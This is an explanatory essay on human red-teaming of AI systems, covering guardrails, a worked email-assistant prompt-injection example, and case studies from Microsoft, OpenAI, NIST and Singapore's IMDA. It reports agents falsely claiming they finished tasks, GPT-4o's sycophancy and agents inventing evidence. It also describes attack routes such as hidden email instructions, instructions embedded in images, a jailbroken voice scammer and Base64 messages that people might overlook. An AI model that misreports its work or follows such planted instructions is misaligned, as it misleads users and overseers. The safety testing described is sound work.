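# What human red-teaming contributes to AI safety: finding unexpected failures and testing whether guardrail fixes hold

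## What human red-teaming is and how an exercise runs

In human red-teaming, people test an AI system by trying to make it behave harmfully or insecurely, changing their approach as they learn. The aim is to find and fix failures before they hurt anyone. The practice came to AI from military planning and computer security. AI companies now use it before they release a model, and outside specialists, government institutes and the organisers of public contests also run exercises.

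### Terms

Most of this testing concerns large language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a large language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to do language tasks such as translating and summarising. A user submits a prompt and the model generates a response. Word selection is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next.

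A guardrail is any measure meant to stop harmful behaviour, such as refusal training, a standing instruction from the developer, a filter or a limit on the tools a model can use. Many filters are classifiers, which are separate models that label inputs or outputs as allowed or disallowed and can block them. Guardrails can block too little or too much, and a harmless request that gets blocked is called a false positive. When NIST (2025), the US standards institute, ran a pilot evaluation of AI applications, it counted both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as violations.

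A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its guardrails forbid. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else plants instructions in an email or web page that the system reads, and the system then acts against the user's wishes. The attack works because language models often have trouble distinguishing the developer's instructions from the data they are processing, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work at Microsoft.

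A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems.

### One exercise, step by step

Suppose a company has built an email assistant. It reads the user's inbox, summarises new messages, drafts replies and sends them when the user approves. The company has instructed the model never to share private documents with strangers, and a classifier checks any message the assistant tries to forward.

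The company first chooses a harm to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from what could go wrong for someone in the real world and working backwards to the attacks that might cause it, since a team that starts from a favourite technique may find failures that don't matter. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, put the question as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Here the risk might be that the user loses a private document because of a stranger who can only send them an email.

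Organizers use that answer to decide whom to recruit. A security tester will know how people hide instructions in messages, while a payroll clerk will know which attachments would do damage if the wrong person received them. The clerk may also think of accidental failures.

The company next decides which version testers will use. An early version without guardrails shows what the underlying model can do, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that later changes may make such findings obsolete. Testing the released product gives the most accurate picture, but by then the public has already been exposed to the risk. The company chooses a nearly finished version with every guardrail on and fills some test inboxes with invented email.

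The testers also need a brief, and its wording can affect the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Some briefs invited any harmful behaviour, while others named a single risk, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. The researchers then adapted the instructions from five human exercises, gave them to an AI attacker and ran 22,500 attacks. Examples of harm in the instructions were associated with higher success rates, and explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. These effects may not carry over to people, who read a brief differently from a language model, but a brief probably does limit which harms an exercise can surface. If the email company asks only about forwarded documents, a tester may not report anything else.

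A tester starts by sending the inbox a message with a hidden instruction to forward a contract. The classifier blocks the forward. She now knows that the model followed the instruction and that only the classifier stopped it, so she looks for a route the classifier does not cover. She changes the hidden instruction, and the assistant writes the contract's terms into a draft reply, addressed to her, for the user to approve. The brief did not cover drafts, but a hurried user might well send this one.

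The tester records the whole transcript. Ahmad and colleagues ask testers for the prompts and responses, the category of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. For an email assistant, the record also needs the contents of the inbox and the version under test. Because responses vary, she repeats the attack. If it works in 7 of 20 tries, the attack success rate is 35% of attempts. Someone counting scenarios instead would record this one as broken because at least one attempt succeeded, so a success rate means little unless the report states what was counted.

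Judging severity is hard. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two language models. Depending on the evaluator and the model, between 1.9% and 7.7% of responses counted as successful attacks, while a human annotator put the figures for the two models at 4.2% and 5.0%. One evaluator counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, while others checked whether the text itself was unsafe. A single member of the research team assigned the human labels, so they are a reference point more than a true answer. The email company must likewise decide whether a leaky draft is a failure when it appears or only when the user sends it.

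The report to the engineers should describe what happened, how often, who would be harmed and which guardrail should have caught it. Sometimes no existing policy covers the finding, and Ahmad and colleagues note that the developer must then decide whether to write one. Our company decides that a draft containing a document requested by a stranger is a failure, whether or not it is sent.

People outside the red team often make the repair. At Microsoft, for example, the red team identifies risks and product teams build the mitigations. The engineers' patch (a change to a guardrail in response to a reported failure) has the classifier inspect drafts as well.

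The last step is the retest, which can take several forms. In a replay test, testers run the known attacks again. In a variant test, they reword the malicious instruction or move it into an attachment. In a fresh-attack test, people are free to invent new attacks on the patched assistant. The company should also test plenty of ordinary mail, because a classifier that blocks every reply mentioning a contract would stop the leak but make the assistant useless to a lawyer.

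### How red-teaming differs from a benchmark

The company could instead have written a benchmark of 200 emails with hidden instructions and counted any forwarded document as a failure. Running each new version of the assistant on the same 200 emails would show whether version five forwards fewer documents than version four. But the leak through drafts would count as a pass, because the assistant forwarded nothing.

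A benchmark fixes the inputs and scoring in advance, which makes its results comparable. A red-teamer may change the input after each response, switch goals, and report a harm that the scoring rule doesn't cover. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish the two activities for this reason, noting that benchmarks measure harms that are already defined, while red-teaming takes much more human effort but can identify new kinds. In a questionnaire, NIST asked its red-teamers whether they had needed to adapt their strategy and whether harmful results had appeared outside the scenario.

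A fixed list of prompts can sometimes elicit worse guardrail violations than human red-teamers do. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, who wrote up the NIST pilot, describe seven applications from five organisations, which were tested with both predefined prompts and human red-teaming. NIST published example scores for three of them, including a guardrail-violation score based on annotators' judgements, where 10 is the worst. A travel planner scored 3.00 on the fixed prompts and 3.87 against red-teamers, and a television guide that had to avoid plot spoilers scored 5.00 and 5.40. A meal planner did worse on the fixed prompts, scoring 5.33 compared with 4.24 against red-teamers. Its eight fixed prompts included a nut allergy, a guest with coeliac disease and a request for the food to be as raw as possible, which may explain the result. Three applications are too few to rank the methods, but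 they show that a well-chosen list can be demanding.

The red-teamers' freedom makes the results of different exercises hard to compare. Feffer and colleagues point out that two exercises testing the same system for the same kind of harm may give testers instructions that have almost nothing in common. If one team makes an assistant fail in 10% of attempts and another makes a rival product fail in 20%, the difference could come from the products, the testers, the instructions or the judges.

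### From war games to language models

The "red" in red-teaming may go back to nineteenth-century Prussia. The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news outlet, repeats an account in which officers trained on a tabletop war game with blue pieces for their own army and red ones for the enemy. The term dates from the United States in the 1960s, when officials in Pentagon war games about Vietnam split into Blue and Red Teams. According to WTOP (2026), a Washington news station, the US military helped popularise the idea during the Cold War by appointing "enemy" teams to challenge its plans.

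Computer security took up the method early. In 1971 the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against Multics, an operating system, according to The CyberWire. By 1997 the National Security Agency was playing the red team in a Defense Department exercise with mock cyberattacks. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that this history still shapes AI red-teaming. Testers picture harm as what a hostile actor does to a system, so they can overlook harm that ordinary users meet without trying, such as a model's prejudice against a dialect.

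The AI company Anthropic ran the best-documented early exercise on language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers and collected 38,961 attacks, compared with about 5,000 conversations in a similar earlier dataset. The researchers told each worker to chat with an assistant and "make the AI behave badly". They suggested some topics but did not define harm. Conversations usually lasted one to four turns. At every turn the worker picked the more harmful of two possible responses, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

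The workers were unknowingly facing twelve models, made up of four types in three sizes each, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The plain model had no particular protection. The prompted model received fourteen example conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The other two types used a scoring model trained on the workers' choices to predict which of two responses people would find less harmful. One, rejection sampling, generated sixteen responses and kept the two with the best scores. The other, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was trained to produce responses that scored well.

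The main result was that RLHF models became harder to red-team as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. Rejection sampling gave strong protection at every size, though often because the assistant answered evasively. The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one, which surprised the researchers because the same kind of prompting had been effective in their earlier tests with fixed inputs.

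Ganguli and colleagues saw the RLHF trend with model size in the scoring model's numbers, but saw no clear trend in the workers' own ratings. Since RLHF trains a model to raise those numbers, some of the improvement may be an artifact of the measure. The workers' ratings are not a firm standard either. When reviewers re-rated a sample of the attacks, agreement on the five-point scale was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

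The dataset of 38,961 attacks has obvious gaps. Although the models were trained partly on computer code, no worker tried to get them to write a malicious program. Anthropic staff who tested the models informally found role-play attacks that the dataset does not contain. Reviewers who sorted a sample of the attacks using twenty topic labels often chose "Other".

Red-teaming spread through companies and to the public in the same years. Microsoft had set up an AI red team in 2018, and OpenAI began bringing in outside experts with its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In 2023, DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference, held a public contest with the White House as a partner. CSET (2024), a Georgetown University research centre, describes the following year's contest as less flashy and more procedural. Participants used testing software from the UK's AI Safety Institute and had to show that a single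 model departed from its own published documentation and that the bad output was likely to recur. Human judges reviewed every report. CSET also noted that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for attacking a model through prompts, whereas many security professionals still took it to mean breaking into networks. Both kinds of testing are relevant to an email assistant.

### Discovering failures and testing repairs

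Ganguli and colleagues used the crowdworkers for two purposes. Their attacks on the prompted model revealed failures and produced the choices used to train the scoring model. Their attacks on the rejection-sampling and RLHF models then tested whether the resulting protections held up. Ahmad and colleagues also list discovering novel risks and stress-testing mitigations as separate goals.

Finding unexpected failures and testing whether fixes hold call for different exercises. To find unexpected failures, it helps for a company to recruit a varied group of testers and give them an open brief, perhaps with access to a version of the system that has few guardrails. The exercise is worthwhile if it uncovers one serious failure mode (a distinct way for the system to go wrong) that nobody had listed. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, because the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

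A repair test starts from a known failure and needs the actual guardrails in place. The company wants to learn how much work it now takes to produce that failure again, so it needs testers with the skill and time to study the patch. If testers fail after an afternoon with a list of old attacks, the company learns little about whether an attacker with a month would succeed.

In practice, looking for new failures and testing fixes overlap. A tester checking the email assistant's new draft filter might find that the stranger can still get the contract through a calendar invitation, even if the filter works as its engineers intended.

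## How people find failures nobody had listed

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI red team published a list of ways in which AI agents can fail. An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions by itself, such as sending messages or running code. The team had compiled the list largely by predicting failures, drawing on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling with other companies and its own early experience. It then spent a year attacking agents already in use. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the results confirmed some predictions, contradicted others and revealed failures nobody had anticipated. The revised list has seven new categories. Some reflect new technology, such as agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, which had gone from research projects to products in the meantime. But testing real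 systems also turned up failures that experienced people had not thought of.

### Following up an odd response

Testers often begin without much of a plan. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the weeks after ChatGPT came out, including research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most worked by hand, out of curiosity about where a model's limits lay. They most often called this "prompt engineering", but the researchers thought "engineering" implied more planning than people described, and one participant compared it to hacking at something with a machete. Participants also copied and altered each other's prompts, so a strange result that one person posted could become someone else's starting point. The researchers recruited from the most visible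 online enthusiasts, and a company's red team may well be more systematic.

To turn a strange response into a finding, a tester has to guess what caused it and change the input to check the guess. If the behaviour returns with the suspected cause and stops without it, she has probably found a failure mode rather than a fluke. She also has to recognise that the behaviour could hurt someone, which is harder when no policy or test mentions it.

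Suppose the tester of the email assistant notices that its summary of a message mentions a salary that the message doesn't contain. She guesses that the figure came from another email in the same inbox. She changes the salary in that email and asks for the summary again, and the new figure appears. When she deletes the email, the figure disappears. The assistant is mixing up the contents of separate messages, so a draft reply to one employee could disclose what another earns. This failure involves no attacker or hidden instruction, and the company's benchmark would not have flagged it because the benchmark counts forwarded documents.

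OpenAI's GPT-4o can listen to speech and reply aloud, and it was supposed to use only a few preset voices. In rare cases during testing, it imitated the user's voice instead. In a clip that OpenAI published, the model suddenly exclaims "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice like the user's.

The main text of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the model, says only that OpenAI observed the voice copying "during testing", not who discovered it. However, the caption to the clip in the web version describes the copied voice as similar to "the red teamer's voice". Three months later Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, stated explicitly that red-teaming had surfaced the behaviour. Neither document identifies the tester or says at what stage of testing it happened or what the tester did next.

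OpenAI already knew that a fraudster might use a speech model to impersonate somebody, but testing showed that the model could also copy a voice when nobody had asked it to. OpenAI published a partial explanation, which linked some instances to short and often inaudible messages from the user, such as those the system picks up when someone is driving in a noisy car or needs to cough.

### Why a scoring rule misses what it does not name

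Most of OpenAI's other tests of GPT-4o's speech could not have caught the model imitating a user's voice. The company converted existing sets of written questions to audio with a speech synthesiser and played them to the model. It then normally scored only the words of the reply, so a correct and polite answer in the user's own voice would pass, and adding more questions would not change that.

OpenAI acknowledged that synthesised questions might not capture background noise or people talking over each other, and noise was one of the conditions it linked to the voice imitation. Once people knew about the problem, it was fairly easy to measure, and OpenAI built a classifier that checks whether the model is speaking in an approved voice.

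For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed it had not. A benchmark that scored only the agent's final message would record a success. Someone would have to suspect that the message was false and check the computer before anyone could write a better scoring rule.

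In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's standard evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy, but some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

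OpenAI launched the update anyway, began withdrawing it within days and later called the launch the wrong decision. The testers were employees trying out the model in conversation, not red-teaming it. They sensed a problem, but several were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a vague unease against favourable numbers. If a tester had shown, for example, that the model praised a plainly dangerous plan, OpenAI might have decided differently.

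### What Microsoft found in more than 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had run over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. The team starts from possible harms, which gives testers a direction without giving them a list of failures to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues ask what a system can do and where people will use it. The same language model might help someone write a short story or summarise patients' records for a hospital, and a mistake in the summaries could do far more damage. A system's abilities also determine which attacks are worth trying, since there is little point in disguising a request in a code that a small model cannot read.

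Many of the team's successful attacks were simple. More complex gradient-based attacks use a model's internal numbers to calculate how to change an input so that the model produces a chosen output. They require a lot of computing and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't allow. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked just as well and sometimes better, though they based this on experience and published no success rates. Their finding fits with a study they cite of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a phishing detector. The attackers had relied on tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

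In one of the team's cases, testers tried various ways to get a model that accepts both pictures and text to help with illegal activities. The model usually refused typed requests but often complied when the instructions were inside a picture. Because the testers kept the goal the same and changed only how they made the request, they could locate the weakness, which Bullwinkel and colleagues attributed to insufficient safety training. The model would have scored well on a benchmark of typed requests, and the people who wrote the benchmark would have had no reason to doubt the score.

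In a second case, the latest models appeared to be more persuasive than older chatbots, and the team wondered what a criminal could do with that ability. They used a jailbreak to make a model accept the goal of scamming someone, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to ordinary speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation.

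Speech software is harmless enough by itself, so testing each component separately would probably not have revealed the danger. The prototype showed that someone could assemble such a system, but Bullwinkel and colleagues reported no trial on potential victims, so their work does not show how many people would fall for it.

The same interest in combinations led the team to attack whole products. In one operation, testers used handwritten prompt injections to discover a system's internal functions, then to make it write a script that ran them. Running the script gave the testers private user data. In another operation, the weak point was an outdated video component, not the AI model.

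Some failures appear only when several AI systems interact, so testing each system alone would miss them. In Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), testers attacked an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each representing a person, exchanged messages and posted in a forum. The testers planted a false accusation against one agent. The accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which added invented evidence.

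Microsoft's testers sometimes play ordinary users instead of attackers, such as a person in distress who might set off a harmful response by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider accidental harm probably worse than the same output obtained by an attacker. They don't explain why, but an ordinary user isn't looking for the harm and may not recognise it. A guardrail designed to detect malicious requests would also miss these cases, because the user hasn't made one.

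The team acted as ordinary users when it tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They sent each prompt to the generator 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand.

The repetition was necessary because the bias lies in how often the generator draws a male boss and a female secretary, which no single image can show. If the generator were equally likely to draw a male or female boss, about 97% of 50-image batches would contain between 18 and 32 female bosses. A batch with only five would be strong evidence of a skew. Bullwinkel and colleagues published four images they described as representative but did not publish the totals, so readers cannot tell how large the bias was.

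### What outside testers found in image and voice products

A new kind of product is a good place to look for unlisted failures because nobody has had time to build reliable benchmarks for it. OpenAI deliberately uses some of its exercises to explore areas that no policy clearly covers, according to its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024).

Outside testers of the image generator DALL-E 2 found that "visual synonyms" could get past its defences against sexually explicit pictures. A visual synonym describes something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing, so the request can seem acceptable even though the picture is not. OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system. Open-ended testing of the next version, DALL-E 3, revealed other gaps, including ones that allowed pictures of self-harm and images that could easily spread misinformation.

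Ahmad and colleagues also report that red-teamers found GPT-4, an earlier language model, could read and write text in encodings such as Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. This ability is not harmful in itself, but it led the testers to ask whether one model could send another a message in a form that people would overlook, which nobody had been measuring. OpenAI then tested whether a second model could decode what the first had written.

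For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases from March to June 2024. In the first, ten people tried an early version, one exchange at a time. In the last, 65 people held live conversations through the iPhone app. Live speech has interruptions, echoes and half-finished sentences that typed tests lack. OpenAI reported that these seemed to weaken the model's safety behaviour, although it called the evidence on audio quality anecdotal. Testers also heard the model speak some languages with a foreign accent. During early testing, some people began talking to the model as if they had a relationship with it, saying things such as "This is our last day together."

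Some testers got the model to repeat false information and conspiracy theories aloud. Language models were already known to do this in writing, but the testers worried that an emotional voice might make the claims more convincing. OpenAI separately studied how persuasive the voice was, with over 3,800 participants in the United States. Recordings of the model shifted political opinions 78% as much as recordings of people did, and conversations with the model 65% as much as conversations with people. A week later there was almost no effect. OpenAI rated the risk from voice persuasion low.

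That result is reassuring about how the model compares with a human speaker, but it only partly addresses the testers' worry. They had asked whether a false claim is more convincing when the model speaks it than when the model writes it, and OpenAI did not report that comparison for the same claims. Still, researchers had something specific to measure because of the testers' suspicion, and the results did not support the most alarming version of it.

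### What a single case proves

A sceptic could reply that this evidence is anecdotal and mostly chosen by the companies that sell the products. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft present five case studies from more than 80 operations. OpenAI describes the risks in its GPT-4o document as illustrative and not exhaustive. Both companies benefit from appearing thorough, and outsiders cannot see how many exercises found nothing or which failures the companies chose not to publish.

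The criticism is fair, but it affects some conclusions more than others. One genuine recording of GPT-4o imitating its user disproves the claim that it never does so, no matter who selected the recording or why. Inie and colleagues make the same point about their interviews, where one person using a method of attack is enough to show that the method exists. A company that publishes a failure has little reason to invent it, though it may choose one it has already fixed.

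Evidence also comes from outside the product companies. *Agents of Chaos* presents eleven case studies, along with some attacks that failed, and its website provides the full record of the agents' chat conversations, so readers can check whether the researchers described a case fairly. The researchers claim only that their findings "establish the existence" of vulnerabilities in realistic settings.

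A case proves that a failure is possible only if the transcript or recording is genuine, somebody recorded which version of the system produced it and which guardrails were on, and people agree that the behaviour is harmful. Even then, it proves this only for that version, not for the next one or a rival product.

A single case is weak evidence of how common a failure is. If a failure occurs independently in a fraction *p* of conversations, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it affects one conversation in 10,000, a team that holds 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of encountering it. At that rate, a product with a million daily conversations would produce about 100 examples a day.

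Working back from test results to the true failure rate is just as uncertain. If testers see a failure once in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, at the 95% confidence level. This range assumes that testers behave like ordinary users, but red-teamers are meant to behave differently. Their persistence can make a failure look more common than it is, and their working conditions can make it look rarer. Someone testing GPT-4o in a quiet office would produce few of the inaudible messages that OpenAI linked to the voice imitation, while a commuter might produce several on one drive.

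Generating fifty images of a secretary and a boss from the same prompt helps a team estimate how often that prompt fails, but not how often the image generator fails across everything people ask it to draw. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that after finding a prompt that causes harm, a team may still not know how often similar prompts would do so, or why the first one worked. To find out how common a failure is in practice, a company would need to sample ordinary use and have a reliable way of recognising the failure.

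A company does not always need to know how often a failure happens before it acts. Frequency matters a great deal in deciding whether to spend a month fixing a chatbot's occasional clumsy answers, but one confirmed case may be enough if a phone assistant can start speaking in its user's voice. OpenAI described this imitation as rare, without saying how rare, and still built a guardrail to stop it.

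## What expert and local knowledge adds

Some failures are obvious to anyone, such as a phone assistant that starts speaking in the wrong voice, but it takes a chemist to notice that a neat set of laboratory instructions leaves out an explosion hazard.

Testers need expert or local knowledge to think of situations in which the system might fail, and whoever judges the answers needs it to recognise a failure. Ahmad and colleagues likewise list writing prompts and evaluating responses as the two main contributions of OpenAI's outside testers.

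Sometimes expertise is needed to write a test but not to mark the answer. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, tested versions of ChatGPT with realistic medical tasks. One invented patient record mentioned near the end that the patient was on "SCDs", inflatable sleeves that squeeze the legs to prevent blood clots. The model reported that the patient was receiving nothing to prevent clots. Few people outside a hospital would think of putting that abbreviation in a test, but anyone given the right answer could mark the model's response.

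### A wrong answer that reads well

For other questions, the hard part is judging the answer. A tester asked a version of GPT-4 with internet access about a woman with chest pain whose electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, didn't show a pattern called ST elevation. Could she be having the type of heart attack named after that pattern? The model answered no, because doctors could not make that diagnosis without ST elevation, but added that another kind of heart attack remained possible.

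The clinician who reviewed this answer for Chang and colleagues rejected it because an ECG records only one moment. If the patient arrives soon after the attack begins, the pattern may not have appeared yet. A second ECG could reveal it, but staff who trusted the chatbot might never order one. A lay reader would probably accept the answer, which is clear, gives a reason and agrees with a medical dictionary. An automated judge told to check it against the definition would also pass it.

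The automated judge in this example is imaginary, and a strong current model may well know about the delay. Whether it would use that knowledge depends partly on whether its instructions focus on the definition or on what a doctor should do next.

Chang and colleagues found that many errors were subtle and slow to check. When a tester asked for references to support advice on pain, GPT-4 supplied three real papers from the right journals, but none of them supported the advice. A program that only checked that the papers existed would have missed the error.

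### Scientists test o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's *o1 system card* summarises what outside scientists found when they tried the models on scientific tasks. The scientists wanted to know how well and how safely the models would help with ordinary requests, and weren't trying to break them.

In biology, the scientists judged the new model significantly better than existing ones at proposing and explaining laboratory protocols, with enough detail for a novice. In chemistry, the protocols also looked plausible, but the safety information was very misleading. The model left out explosion hazards, toxic by-products, carcinogens and solvents that melt glassware, and it suggested unsuitable ways of containing chemicals. Novices, who would have the most use for such a protocol, would be the least likely to notice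 what was missing.

Expert judgement can also lower the estimate of a risk. The model did not always refuse requests about making nerve agents, but the scientists concluded that these lapses posed no significant risk because it could not plan the synthesis. A reader without chemistry training might have considered them the worst result of the exercise. Experts would need to recheck that conclusion for each more capable model. OpenAI published the assessment as a short table of verdicts without saying how many questions they were based on, so outsiders cannot tell how often the chemistry advice was dangerous.

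OpenAI had members of its network of outside testers talk to the full o1 model and GPT-4o side by side, without knowing which was which. The testers used their own expertise to choose topics. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024), they rated o1 safer in about 60% of the conversations that produced at least one unsafe response, and GPT-4o safer in about 28%.

The cases where o1 did worse are more informative than the overall score. When someone asked how to attach a rope for rock climbing, o1 engaged more deeply than GPT-4o, which made a climber more likely to rely on it for a dangerous task. A scoring rule that rewarded detail would have rated o1's answer higher. Some testers also disagreed with OpenAI's policies. On certain health questions, for example, o1 avoided linking the answer to a person's traits even where this would have better informed the advice.

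### Clinicians and users in distress

Microsoft's red team often uses language models to judge the responses of other models. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this works well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content. They find it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In several operations, the team could not assess a response on its own or with a language model, so it called in specialists.

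Chang and colleagues brought together 80 people, including clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. Working in teams, the participants wrote 376 test prompts and put them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access. The researchers later added GPT-4o, for a total of 1,504 responses. Six medically trained reviewers then reviewed and discussed the responses.

The study classed 20.1% of the responses as inappropriate, meaning unsafe, inaccurate, biased or careless with private information. Just over half of these contained factual errors. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of inappropriate responses, at 25.8%, and GPT-4 without internet access had the lowest, at 16.5%. For 81 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate answer but at least one newer version did not. Each version answered each prompt only once, so chance may explain some of these reversals.

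Several prompts drew on knowledge of what can go wrong in patient care. In one, a doctor wanted an empathetic letter to leave in the lobby of a man's workplace, telling him that he had brain cancer. GPT-4 wrote the letter, even though the man's colleagues could have read the diagnosis before he did. A judge looking only for medical errors or unkind language might have missed that risk. In another test, testers changed only the patient's race, and the model's plan after a fall included pain management for White patients but not for Black patients.

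Like other red-teaming results, the 20.1% figure doesn't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. Clinicians and engineers worked together, so the results don't show how many of the failures the engineers would have missed alone.

Users in distress are a harder case, because a reply can be warm and factually correct yet fail to ask whether the person is safe. In conversations lasting several turns, Microsoft's testers have played users who have lost a loved one, want mental health advice or say they intend to harm themselves. The team has been writing guidelines for these tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and rank the possible harm to the user by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues described the guidelines as unfinished and reported no results for the chatbots.

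*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) measured whether clinicians agree about replies of this kind. AI models played users at varying risk of suicide, and chatbots responded. Six clinicians rated 90 of these conversations, with three rating each one on five aspects of safety. They chose "high potential for harm" in 23.9% of their ratings. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

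Agreement between the clinicians was fairly high, but their disagreements were not always minor. In the most common type, 63 of the 229 disagreements, one clinician considered a reply "best practice" and another saw a high potential for harm. The clinicians were judging computer-generated conversations, so the study tests their judgement and not their ability to think of attacks.

An earlier trial of the same evaluation somewhat supports Microsoft's caution about automated judges. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians rated chatbot behaviour as actively damaging 7% of the time, but the automated judge never used that rating. The clinicians did not agree very well with one another either, which the paper attributes partly to their limited training in the scoring guide.

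### Language and culture

One of Microsoft's tests gives a reason to doubt that every language needs its own red team. The company trained its Phi-3.5 language models for safety only in English, and its red team then tested them in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, though they give no figures. All four languages are well represented online, and the team said that languages with less available text needed further study. It also said that testers would have to redefine harm for different political and cultural settings as well as translate their prompts.

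In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies from nine Asia-Pacific countries for a red-teaming challenge. Before the event, the specialists decided which stereotypes were of most concern in their own countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the Indian group prioritised caste and the South Korean group prioritised physical appearance.

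The testers posed as ordinary users and questioned four models in English and in a language of their region. They submitted 2,209 responses as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. Questions that invited a compliment, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were particularly good at drawing out bias. A guardrail that looks for insults would probably miss a biased compliment, but someone from another province would notice the problem.

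Testers in the exercise needed only one prompt for 86.1% of their successes, but the scoring system encouraged single prompts. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes. IMDA treats this as a sign that guardrails are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced the result. Because the figure is a share of successes rather than a success rate, it may partly reflect that testers who think in a language such as Thai have more ideas for prompts in that language.

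A second exercise, in January 2026, allowed a better comparison because testers attacked the same seven challenges in English and in a regional language. The more than 80 testers, from 14 countries, tried to extract secrets from simulated AI applications. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates per attempt. Attacks that exploited how a model processes unusual spellings and encodings succeeded in 52.5% of attempts in regional languages, compared with 21.6% in English. Attacks that presented the request as part of another task succeeded about equally often, at 47.3% in regional languages and 46.3% in English. Attacks that relied on politeness, authority or other social conventions succeeded less often in regional languages, at 26.3% compared with 37.6% in English.

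Using a regional language helped with some attacks but not others, and it made cultural attacks less successful, even though local knowledge might seem most useful there. The applications ran on small open models, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models. Practice on one version of a challenge may also have helped testers with the other.

The Vietnamese testers quickly found a gap in how the Vietnamese applications interpreted requests, and they finished the easy challenges within 30 minutes. When they tried Vietnamese prompts on applications set up in other languages, such as Malay, they did not get comparable results. A weakness in one language may therefore not predict weaknesses in another, which makes it hard for a single multilingual team to replace local testers.

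### Testers who face the stereotype themselves

Nationality is only a rough guide to what someone knows, since people in the same country face different prejudices. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, which many Koreans look down on. Outsiders can mistake this prejudice for a fair judgement of ability because admission to prestigious universities supposedly depends on effort alone.

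Each participant had 45 minutes with a familiar chatbot, usually ChatGPT, and an optional set of general attack strategies. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. The tutor wondered whether people really talked like that and wrote a role-play in which a parent interviews such a tutor and then gossips about it to a friend. Other participants set their scenes at job interviews, family meals and blind dates.

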